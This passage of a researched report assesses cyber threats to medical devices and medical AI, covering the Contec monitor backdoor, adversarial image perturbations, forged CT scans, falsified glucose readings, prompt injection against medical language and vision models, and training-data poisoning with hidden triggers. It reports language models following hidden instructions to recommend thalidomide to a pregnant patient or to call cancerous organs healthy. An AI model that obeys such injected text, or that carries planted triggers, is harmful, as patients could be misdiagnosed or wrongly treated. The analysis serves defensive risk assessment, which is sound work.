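GE HealthCare issued two recalls for similar problems earlier in the year. In one, a program that displays medical images, including mammograms, could expose users' login details on a workstation. Someone who found them might be able to manipulate data or make the system unavailable (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0*, 2026). The notice covers 40 units, which hospitals could keep using with precautions. The other recall involved a weakness in how a server connected to CT scanners checks who is logging in (Iversen, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*, 2026). In both cases the FDA gave software design as the cause.

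### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor without AI that displays a patient's vital signs, including heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. On January 30, 2025, US authorities warned that its software contained a hidden function. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that all three software versions tested would try to contact a fixed internet address registered to a university. If the connection succeeded, the monitor would overwrite its own files with files from that address without checking them. Whoever controlled the address could potentially take over the monitor.

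The monitor also sent out patient data. CISA's researchers set up a simulated network with an invented patient and attached a blood pressure cuff and other sensors. As soon as the monitor started, it connected to the simulated address and began to transmit the patient's details and readings. The researchers also saw the monitor try to reach the university's address for its hidden file-copying function, but they observed no communication with that address.

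CISA and some researchers disagree about what the function was for. CISA considered it very unlikely to be a normal way of updating the software, since it kept no record of versions and didn't check the files. The researchers, quoted in SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*, concluded that it was an insecure design rather than a deliberate backdoor. The answer matters for judging Contec's intentions, but a hospital has the same weakness on its network either way.

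The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) stated that the agency knew of no related cyber incidents, injuries or deaths, and this statement remained after an update in July 2025. But CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* (2025) warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at the same time.

The monitor could affect the AI models that some hospitals use to estimate from vital signs whether a patient is about to get worse. If an attacker made a compromised monitor report normal oxygen for a patient who was short of it, the model would process a false number. This is called false data injection. Nurses might notice, since the bedside screen would probably show the false reading too, and the FDA told staff to look for monitors whose readings didn't match the patient's actual condition.

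Fixing the flaw can also disrupt how hospitals use the monitor. Contec's first attempts didn't work. In one version, the company removed a command that switched on the network connection, but the hidden function switched it on again. The patch released in July 2025 removed networking altogether, so staff can read a patched monitor only at the bedside. An AI model that relied on the monitor's readings would stop receiving them, so the patch would make the AI unavailable even without an attack.

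### Why a count of flaws is not a count of attacks

The best-known count of vulnerabilities in medical products is in the *2023 State of Cybersecurity for Medical Devices and Healthcare Systems*, by Health-ISAC (a group through which health organisations share information on threats) and the security companies Finite State and Securin. The report found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 products. People had published working ways to exploit 160 of them (16%). The share was similar in the older government records that Mitra and colleagues examined, where 18 of 140 vulnerabilities (13%) had a published exploit.

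Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws across all kinds of software, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, they would have used about 14 of the 993 medical flaws. This is only a rough illustration, because medical products may attract less attention than web browsers and office software, and hospitals that rarely look for intrusions will miss some exploitation.

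The number of recorded flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. More than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and it doesn't mean that software became twice as insecure in a year. Even at a stable exploitation rate of 1.4%, though, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones.

Even a perfect count of exploited flaws wouldn't give the number of attacks. Criminals can use one flaw in a popular program against thousands of organisations, or get in without exploiting a software flaw. The intruder at Intuitive used an employee account obtained through phishing, and the one at AdaptHealth, a supplier of home medical equipment, tricked their way into an account linked to an outside contractor. Neither intrusion would add to a list of vulnerabilities in medical devices. By contrast,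 the Contec monitor has three serious flaws on the list but no known attack.

One way to try to count attacks directly is to survey healthcare managers. In 2026, RunSafe Security surveyed more than 550 healthcare decision-makers about medical device security. The company sells software that protects devices from attack, so it gains if buyers see the problem as serious. The survey also relies on managers to judge what counts as an attack on a device, so it is better evidence of what buyers worry about than of how often attackers reach a device.

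### What the attackers wanted

The attackers behind ransomware and the demand sent to iRhythm wanted money. Money is also a likely reason to steal records like those at Baylor Genetics, where the exposed information may have included Social Security numbers and financial account details as well as test results. The attack on Stryker seems to have been political. TechCentral.ie's *Stryker experiencing widespread outage due to cyberattack* reports that Handala, a group that presents itself as pro-Iranian activists, claimed responsibility, and that Palo Alto Networks believes the group is part of Iran's intelligence ministry. Handala claimed to have wiped data, and Irish news reports cited in Krebs on Security's *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (2026) said that Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland.

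Attackers can make money or get publicity without understanding a medical AI model. Ransomware already makes money, and shutting down a factory attracts more publicity than making an X-ray tool slightly less accurate. For most of the attackers seen so far, stopping a device is easier and more useful than making it give wrong answers.

But motive may not be the only reason the 2026 attacks didn't affect devices. Stryker, Intuitive and Medtronic all said their products were separate from the office systems the intruders entered. If Handala couldn't reach Stryker's products, the lack of tampering is weak evidence that it didn't want to tamper with them. A manufacturer that connects its AI service more closely to its office network can't assume that the next intruder will get no further than the office systems.

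## How hard is it to make a working device give a wrong result?

Researchers who have a copy of a medical AI model and control its input can make it fail almost every time. They have cut the accuracy of image models to zero with changes that people can't see, and they have added fake tumours to CT scans, which radiologists then diagnosed as cancer. But none of the experiments below attacked an authorised AI device in use in a hospital. An attacker would first have to get access to the images or measurements there, which is probably harder than fooling the model. Language models are easier to mislead, because an attacker can do it with ordinary text.

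### Changes too small to see

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three models from public data. One looked for pneumothorax on chest X-rays, one for diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina) in photographs of the eye, and one for melanoma in photographs of the skin. The researchers then attacked each model with a standard method that alters an image in small steps:

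next image = current image + a × sign(∇L)

Here L is the model's error, or how far its answer is from the correct one. For each pixel, ∇L is how fast the error changes as the pixel gets brighter, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that change, up or down. Each step changes every pixel by a small amount, a, in the direction that increases the error. The researchers took 20 steps and kept every pixel within 0.02 of its original value. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they often do, that is about 5 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

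Calculating ∇L exactly requires the model's weights. The researchers also tested an attacker who doesn't have them. This attacker trains a second model of the same design, uses it to calculate the changes to the images, and sends the altered images to the first model. The changes often still work because models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses. The table gives the proportion of images that each model classified correctly.

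| Task | Unaltered images | Attacker has the weights | Attacker has only a substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, because the attack altered every image to make the model give the wrong answer. The results with a substitute model are more relevant to a hospital, but they still depend on the attacker knowing the model's design. Finlayson and colleagues considered this realistic because most successful medical image models in the research literature were based on one of a few standard designs. The study doesn't show how well the attack would work if a manufacturer used an unpublished design and trained it on private images.

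The researchers also tried patches, visible patterns that cover part of an image. One patch works on many images, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate new changes for every patient. Patches made with a substitute model cut accuracy below 10% on all three tasks. For comparison, the researchers pasted in real images that the models had rated as very clear examples of the wrong answer, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. An eye doctor could attach a patch to a camera lens and alter every photograph without touching a computer, but anyone who looked at the photographs would see the patch.

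Algorithms that read text can be vulnerable too. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a follow-up article in *Science* by Finlayson and several co-authors, gave the example of a hypothetical algorithm that rates a patient's opioid risk. Carefully chosen synonyms in the notes might be enough to make it give a wrong rating. In a 2019 summary, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the co-authors worked, said that such attacks had yet to make a significant impact outside research.

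Other researchers have looked for ways to block these attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) examined how easily the changes can be detected in medical images, and later work proposed detectors and more resistant models. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tested five published defences and got past all of them. The designers of those defences hadn't considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adjusts the changes to fool both it and the model. Levy and colleagues concluded that hospitals would do better to secure their networks and sign images digitally. Newer defences may be stronger, but a manufacturer has little reason to trust one that nobody has tested against an informed attacker.

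### Scans that fool the radiologist too

Other experiments change what the scan shows, so that it fools people as well as the model. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, did this with lung cancer on three-dimensional CT scans. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one model to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first gets better at producing convincing fakes. Their GAN redrew a small cube of lung to add or remove a tumour, matching the surrounding tissue.

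Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that any were fake. The researchers had added tumours to 30, removed tumours from 30 and left 20 unaltered. The added tumours fooled the radiologists about 99% of the time, and the removals about 95% of the time. The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. The paper's results section reports that 70% of the added tumours and 90% of the removals still fooled them, while its introduction gives 60% and 87%. The difference hardly matters with only five scans of each kind. Knowing about the attack helped the radiologists a little, but not enough to be a reliable defence.

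The researchers also ran the first 80 scans through the AI model that had won a 2017 competition for detecting lung cancer. It classified all 30 sets of added tumours as cancer. The paper describes the model as completely fooled, although its detailed results show that the model still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the GAN had removed.

The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, using software to paste ready-made tumours into ten scans. One of the radiologists, who knew to look for fakes, recognised all ten. So in 2019, making a convincing forgery took real skill in machine learning.

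Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could reach such scans. With the hospital's permission, they entered a radiology department at night and connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the PACS network, which took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and could intercept its images because the hospital sent them unencrypted. The supplier of the PACS software, which had more than 2,000 installations, said that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because it wasn't common practice. The test covered one hospital several years ago, but it is the best evidence here that an outsider can gain access to scans.

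In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) did a similar experiment with mammograms. They collected images from 1,284 women at one American medical centre, trained a model to detect cancer, and tested it on 438 images, of which it classified 363 correctly. They then used GANs to add signs of cancer to the healthy images and remove them from the cancerous ones. The changes made the model give a wrong result for 251 of the 363 images (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 with cancer and 209 of the 319 without. The model was not a strong one, since it had missed 30 of the 74 cancers in the unaltered images.

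Five breast radiologists also tried to tell the real mammograms from the altered ones. They spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Across real and altered images together, they were right between 53% and 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Experience didn't seem to help, since the radiologist with 14 years of it spotted the fewest fakes. After a training session with pairs of real and altered images, two of the five spotted clearly more fakes, while the least experienced radiologist's detection rate fell from 44% to 27%. The radiologists saw only the images, whereas a radiologist at work could also check the patient's notes and earlier mammograms.

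Both experiments are closer to false data injection than to the invisible changes that Finlayson and colleagues tested. If someone erases a tumour from a scan and the model reports no tumour, its result is correct for the altered image, so a better model wouldn't necessarily resist the attack.

Making a fake has become much easier since then. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays. Half were real and half were AI-generated, some with ChatGPT. When the researchers asked whether anything was unusual in the ChatGPT images, without mentioning fakes, only 41% of the radiologists identified AI-generated ones. Once they knew some X-rays were fake, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, and individual scores on the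 ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of them hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

This study tested whether people can recognise fakes. It didn't test an attack on an AI device or show that anyone could get a fake X-ray into a patient's record. A completely artificial image would also have to match the patient. Finlayson and colleagues note that X-rays and retinal photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's old ones. An altered version of the patient's own scan, like those in the CT experiment, would be more likely to pass this check.

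### False readings in a glucose system

A radiologist normally reads the scan whatever the AI reports. In diabetes care, a patient at home may act on the software's output without asking anyone, or a pump may act on it automatically. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examines such a system. A sensor on the patient's body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the readings to a phone app over Bluetooth. A model on a server predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app then displays a suggested insulin dose or sends it to a pump. If the model predicts high glucose in someone whose glucose is low, the extra insulin could kill them.

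The researchers took a commercial app, Dreamed Advisor Pro, as their example. Because the company keeps its model secret, they attacked a published glucose-prediction model instead, using data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They assumed the attacker could change the sensor's readings and see, but not change, other data on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses. They also assumed the attacker didn't know the model's design or weights. Software searched for false readings that were physically possible and would push the prediction into the high range.

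The attack's success rate depended on the patient and on whether they had eaten. When the patient's true glucose was normal, the attack succeeded 67% to 100% of the time during fasting and 44% to 98% of the time after a meal. When it was low, which is the more dangerous case, the attack succeeded 72% to 100% of the time during fasting and 28% to 100% after a meal. The attack was harder after meals because the threshold for high glucose is higher then (180 mg/dL instead of 125), so the false readings had to be further from the true value.

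Every false reading was itself in the high range, so a simple program with no AI would probably have made the same mistake. More surprisingly, the false readings sometimes failed to cause a wrong prediction. The researchers suggest that some patients' richer histories may have produced a more robust model. They measured wrong predictions, not wrong doses, so the study doesn't show how much extra insulin a pump would have delivered or whether a safety limit would have stopped it.

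The researchers also relied on earlier work to show that someone could intercept the Bluetooth connection. An attacker would normally have to be near the patient, so the attack threatens a chosen individual more than thousands of users at once. A finger-prick test could expose the attack, because the attacker couldn't change those readings, but the patient would need a reason to do one. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on such a system.

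The same paper found a published attack on a similar type of model for each of 20 FDA-authorised AI devices. For six of them, the researchers had to guess what type of model the device used. They say that finding such an attack doesn't prove the device is vulnerable. The method is useful for deciding what to test. A manufacturer's threat modelling also includes working out which connected equipment could carry false data to a model.

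### What an attacker would need in a clinic

The experiments assume very different kinds of access.

| Study | Where the attacker alters the data | What the attacker knows or has | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | The image before it reaches the model | The model's weights, or at least its design | Anyone who compares the result with the image |
| Mirsky and colleagues | The scan before the radiologist reads it | Public scans to train a GAN | The radiologist |
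| Zhou and colleagues | The mammogram before it reaches the model | Mammograms from the same medical centre | The radiologist |
| Elnawawy and colleagues | The connection between the sensor and the phone | The patient's other data, but not the model | The patient |

To attack the chest X-ray tool from outside, someone would first have to break into the hospital's network and alter each X-ray in the moments before the PACS forwards it. A person couldn't do this by hand, so the intruder would need software that did it automatically. Mirsky and colleagues designed their attack to run automatically because a radiologist may read a scan right after the machine takes it.

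Insiders can make a device give a wrong result more easily than outsiders can. Chang and colleagues point out that clinicians can usually send data to a model and see its results, whereas patients generally can't unless they supply their own data, as in telemedicine. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist who earns a fee for every operation. An insurer pays only if an AI model confirms from a photograph that the operation is necessary, so the dermatologist makes invisible changes to the photographs of borderline cases. The dermatologist takes the photographs and so doesn't need to break into any system. The attack would work only if an insurer relied on such a model, and in 2018 insurers' use of these models was only a prediction.

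The second obstacle is that an attacker may not know the details of the model. Levy and colleagues argue that an attacker could often buy the product and extract the model. That seems plausible if the weights are on a server in the hospital, but a customer never receives them if the model runs in the manufacturer's cloud. The attacker could then train a substitute model, though Levy and colleagues accept that this may not work. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the study of practitioners discussed earlier, also suggests that outsiders rarely get much access to companies' models.

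An attacker without the weights could instead send the device one altered image after another and keep the changes that work. If the attacker needed 10,000 tries, the search would take around six hours on a local server or just over three days on a cloud server, at the speeds Milvue measured for SmartChest. It would also add 10,000 examinations to the server's log, which a hospital that checked its logs would notice. The chest X-ray tool makes the search harder still because it returns only "suspected finding" or nothing, so the attacker can't see whether a change has moved the score slightly in the right direction.

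The changes also have to survive any processing the product applies to an image before the model receives it. An original chest X-ray might have 6 million pixels (2,000 by 3,000), while the model works with 250,000. If the software shrinks the image by averaging, each pixel the model receives combines 24 original ones, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel would largely cancel out. An attacker who knows how the software shrinks images can avoid this by making all 24 pixels brighter or all darker, but without that knowledge the attack may fail.

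Medical images are easier to attack than a self-driving car's view of a road sign. Finlayson and colleagues note that hospitals take them in standard positions with standard exposure, so an attacker's changes don't have to work from many angles or in different light. This helps only an attacker who already has access to the image.

These obstacles suggest that much of the research assumes attackers have more access than most outsiders do. The research also concentrates on evasion, a kind of attack that hospitals have hardly seen. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of the security studies they reviewed dealt with evasion and only 8.2% with making a model unavailable, although real incidents usually disrupt hospital systems through loss of service.

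Researchers have a good reason to assume a powerful attacker when they test a defence. Levy and colleagues broke five defences that had looked effective only because their designers assumed a weak attacker. But a 100% success rate for an attacker who has the model's weights is very little evidence of how likely an attack is. A manufacturer can reasonably use such results to decide what to protect without treating them as an estimate of how often patients will be harmed.

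### The objection that an attacker could fool the doctor instead

Someone who can alter a patient's scan may be able to fool the doctor directly, in which case the AI adds little danger. The CT experiment supports this objection, because radiologists working without an AI model misdiagnosed nearly every altered case. A hospital without AI would therefore be exposed to the same attack.

Invisible changes, by contrast, make the model give a wrong answer but leave the disease visible in the image. Zhou and colleagues think a radiologist could easily catch these attacks because the model's answer doesn't match the image. Such an attack on the chest X-ray tool could still delay a diagnosis.

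The objection is therefore fairly strong for triage tools, where a radiologist reads every image, but weaker where no clinician checks the result. In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first AI system that could diagnose a disease from images without a clinician's input. It detects eye disease caused by diabetes. If an invisible change to the photograph makes such a system miss the disease, the patient may go home without a referral, and no specialist will have looked at the photograph. Similarly, no doctor checks each of the glucose system's predictions before the patient or the pump responds.

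It also doesn't apply to fraud. The dermatologist in the earlier example is trying to fool the insurance company, not a doctor, and wants the photograph to look normal to anyone there who checks it. In borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis, a human reviewer would find it very hard to show that the model's answer was wrong.

How much a doctor protects against a wrong AI result depends on how independently the doctor reads. None of these studies measured whether a radiologist who sees a wrong AI result becomes more likely to make the same mistake. If radiologists come to rely on the AI to rule out disease, the same invisible change becomes more dangerous.

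### Devices that use language models

Prompt injection takes less expertise than any of the attacks above. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of input, so it may treat a sentence in a patient's file as a command. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, a substitute model or pixel-by-pixel calculations. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* notes that people on sites such as Reddit have worked out by hand how to get past the safeguards of commercial models.

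Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a language model. The conversations covered 12 medical scenarios, including a pregnant woman with nausea and a patient with a severe cough. In half of them, software secretly added text to the patient's messages to steer the model towards an unsuitable treatment. Some of this text used details of the case to make the treatment seem reasonable, and some cited invented studies or guidelines.

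The models recommended the unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with added text (94.4%), and in 4 of the 108 without it. All three models were small and cheap. With the added text, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended the treatment every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations. When the simulated patient asked for follow-up advice two turns later, the models still recommended it in 75 of the 108 conversations.

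In October 2025, the researchers tried a different method on three larger models. They tested only the most dangerous scenario, in which the model recommends thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack worked in all five tries on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the models recommended the drug without the attack.

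The results don't show that the newer Claude model was less safe than Claude 3 Haiku, which had refused to recommend thalidomide in all three tries. The researchers had since refined the attack and moved the hidden text from partway through the conversation to the start. There were also very few tries, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%.

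Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker had more access than the phrase "prompt injection" might suggest. In the second experiment, malicious code in the patient's web browser changed the messages before they reached the model. Such code could probably also replace the model's answer on the screen, which would work against any model, however resistant. The 94.4% therefore measures how often the models followed hidden instructions, not how easily an attacker could deliver them.

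Instructions hidden in a document or an image are more worrying for a hospital, because the attacker doesn't need to control anyone's computer. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on four models that can interpret images, using CT scans, ultrasound, skin photographs, microscope slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They asked each model to describe the image, and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an earlier image. Some of the instructions written in images were too small or too low in contrast for a person to notice readily.

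The table gives the share of cancers that each model missed, and the success rate that the researchers calculated from the difference.

| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

Hard-to-see, low-contrast attack text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. As a defence, the researchers told the models to behave ethically. This cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but made no significant difference to the others. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content didn't help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

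An attacker could realistically deliver such an image. Patients often bring scans from other clinics on a disc, and Clusmann and colleagues point out that someone could add the instruction before the files reach the hospital. People with no access to the hospital could also attack a model that summarises referral letters or patients' emails. But here too, a radiologist who opens the scan can still see the tumour, so the danger is greatest where staff act on the summary without looking at the original.

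The models in both studies were general-purpose products, not regulated medical devices. Even without an attack, the ones that Clusmann and colleagues tested missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers, which would make them a poor basis for a diagnostic tool. The FDA's list still has no devices that use a language model, so the results are a warning about devices that manufacturers may submit in future, and about chatbots that patients and clinicians already use without FDA authorisation. A manufacturer could add safeguards, such as software that removes text from images before the model reads them, but neither study tested a finished medical product that had them.

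All of these models now have successors, and the two studies provide no success rate for those. The larger models of late 2025 still followed hidden instructions in 14 of 15 tries, so greater capability alone had not solved the problem by then. Clusmann and colleagues expect the problem to be hard to fix, because developers train the models to follow the text they receive, and a hidden instruction is part of that text.

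## Can outsiders corrupt the training data or recover patient data from a model?

An outsider would probably find it hard to corrupt the training data of a typical imaging device or to recover patient data from its model. Experiments show that a few hundred malicious samples can poison a model, but the largest experiments used language models that learn from web text, and device makers usually get their images from particular hospitals. Staff at those hospitals have better opportunities to poison a model, as do companies that supply data or ready-made models. Attacks that recover patient data from a model reveal much less than a stolen database would. In most of the studies below, the attacker already had to know a lot about a patient and learned one more fact, with moderate confidence.

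### Lower accuracy and hidden triggers

The simplest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at its whole task. If someone at a contributing hospital swapped the labels on hundreds of chest X-rays, the tool would miss more collapsed lungs. The manufacturer would probably see this when it tested the tool on images held back from training. The attack might delay the product, but the faulty tool is unlikely to reach patients.

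A backdoor is harder to find. The poisoned images teach the model that a particular mark means "no finding", while the rest of the training data teaches it the ordinary task. If t is the mark and x is an X-ray of a collapsed lung, the finished tool behaves like this:

f(x) = "flag", but f(x + t) = "no finding"

The held-back images don't contain the mark, so the tool gets its usual score on them. Testing more ordinary images doesn't help.

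Poisoning can also target a group of patients. Unlike with a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to alter anyone's scan after release. Suppose the tool misses every collapsed lung in a group that makes up 2% of patients. A test with 300 collapsed lungs would include about six from that group, and the tool's detection rate would fall from 93% to about 91%. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The manufacturer would notice only if it tested that group separately, with many more than six cases.

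### Two experiments on language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiment on hidden triggers up to that time. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase into the training text.

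The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. These models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. These results suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

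The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning is closer to what a company would do if it adapted a general model for medicine. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

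But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtle medical error might take more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether a trigger planted early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related test, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested medical misinformation without a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) with misinformation about vaccines. Replacing this 0.001% of the text, equivalent to about 2,000 fake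 articles, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The team needed only 24 hours to generate 150,000 articles.

NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that the most popular open medical benchmarks couldn't identify the poisoned models. A separate program detected 91.9% of the malicious content by comparing the models' answers with a database of known biomedical relationships. A manufacturer could therefore learn more by checking a model's answers against outside knowledge than by running another benchmark.

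### From language models to hospital devices

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) apply such findings to hospitals in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They ran no new experiments, but reviewed 41 security studies and wrote eight attack scenarios, which they describe as projections and "not documented incidents". In one, an insider with PACS access poisons a pneumonia detector so that it misses the disease in a particular demographic group. In another, a group of people make fake visits to doctors and recite scripted symptoms so that false records enter the data used to train later models.

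The researchers rated their confidence as "medium" for five scenarios, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and "low" for three. None got "high", which required direct support from healthcare studies. They also estimated that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, partly because privacy law makes it difficult to compare patients across institutions. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement, since they had no real cases to measure.

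Abtahi and colleagues state that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, however large the dataset is. Souly and colleagues provide good evidence for this in language models, but they didn't test image models. In a typical device's training set, such as SmartChest's, their figure of 250 samples would be 2.6% of the images, and if all 250 showed a pneumothorax, they would be 35% of the examples of that condition. An attacker might need far fewer for such a small model. But a person could check all 713 pneumothorax X-rays in a few days, which isn't possible with the 260 billion tokens used to train a language model.

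### How device makers get their data

Language-model developers collect text from websites that strangers can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That is 270 times the share that Alber and colleagues needed.

A company that makes an X-ray tool can't rely on the open web in the same way, because hospitals don't normally put patients' scans there. It generally needs an agreement with each hospital, so it should know where its images came from. To poison a dataset like SmartChest's, an outsider would have to break into one of four French institutions or the manufacturer, or recruit someone who works there.

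Expert labelling is another obstacle. If the manufacturer's own radiologists label the images, a dishonest hospital employee can't corrupt the training data just by sending in an image of a collapsed lung marked "no finding". The employee would have to alter the image so that the model learns something false even when the label is correct, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. Labels that a program extracts from old hospital reports give much less protection, because no expert looks at the image again.

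Tests on outside data, like the ones Milvue and Qure.ai ran, also help, because an insider at a hospital that supplied training data couldn't have altered the test images. Those tests would probably have revealed general damage to the model, but they wouldn't have revealed a hidden trigger. If the model is locked, an attacker has to corrupt the training data before release or before an update.

Healthcare practitioners seem to regard insiders as a realistic threat. In a newer version of their review, Chang and colleagues asked 106 American practitioners how feasible it would be for different groups to access or alter training data. Cybercriminals got the highest average rating (5.14), followed by cloud AI providers (4.92) and healthcare practitioners (4.78). Patients got the lowest (2.19). Only about 1% of the respondents were IT administrators, so the ratings are better evidence of whom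 practitioners suspect than of each group's ability to access or alter the data.

### Ways in that remain open

Some developers train on public datasets, as Finlayson and colleagues did for all three models they attacked. An attacker usually can't change the official copy of such a dataset, but could publish an altered copy or contribute a new dataset. Chang and colleagues suggest that researchers who collect original data or build widely used models may be best placed to do damage, because many others build on their work. A company that downloads a public dataset also has no contract with the people who labelled it and may not be able to ask them about a suspicious image.

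A developer can also download a base model someone else trained and adapt it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited an open language model to spread misinformation on chosen subjects. They then posted it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how people might unknowingly download a corrupted model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false medical facts into a model, and the errors spread to related answers.

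Both of these are examples of model poisoning. A developer can check whether someone swapped the file in transit by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the publisher lists, but this doesn't show whether the publisher's own model was already poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a poisoned base model from a single supplier affects 50 to 200 institutions at once.

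In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without sending their images to the manufacturer. The manufacturer receives only each hospital's changes to the model's weights, so it can't check the images for wrong labels. A compromised hospital could also make up its changes without training on any data. The manufacturer can limit the damage by ignoring or shrinking changes that differ greatly from those of other hospitals. But a hospital with unusual patients will also send unusual changes, and those may be the ones that would help the model with rare diseases.

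If a manufacturer retrains its model on, say, a year of X-rays from its customers, an intruder who altered images at one hospital could influence the next version as well as the current results. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that a large number of clean images from other customers may not weaken the attack. According to Chang and colleagues, hospitals rarely update their medical models, so attackers don't often get this opportunity. They will get it more often if manufacturers make more use of change control plans that cover retraining.

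*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often more pressing than data poisoning for language-model tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. An attacker who can put an instruction in a patient's file has little reason to spend a year trying to influence a training set.

### How a warfarin formula revealed a gene

Research on model inversion began with a medical example, the dosing of the blood thinner warfarin. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Part of this difference is genetic, so researchers have developed formulas that predict a patient's dose from their genes, age, weight and other facts. They publish the formulas but often keep the patients' data private.

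Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether someone could use such a formula to infer a patient's genes from their dose. They built a dosing model from the records of 2,644 patients and tried to work out each patient's version of VKORC1, a gene that affects the response to warfarin. A person's version is G/G, A/G or A/A. The attacker knows the formula and its typical error, how common each version is, and some facts about the patient, including the dose that eventually worked.

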